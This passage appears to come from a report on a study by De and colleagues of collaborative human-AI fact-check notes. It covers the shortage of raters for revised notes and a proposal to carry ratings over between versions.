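The main obstacle was a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each improvement took more of the volunteers' time. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using people who rated both versions to estimate how much opinion had changed.
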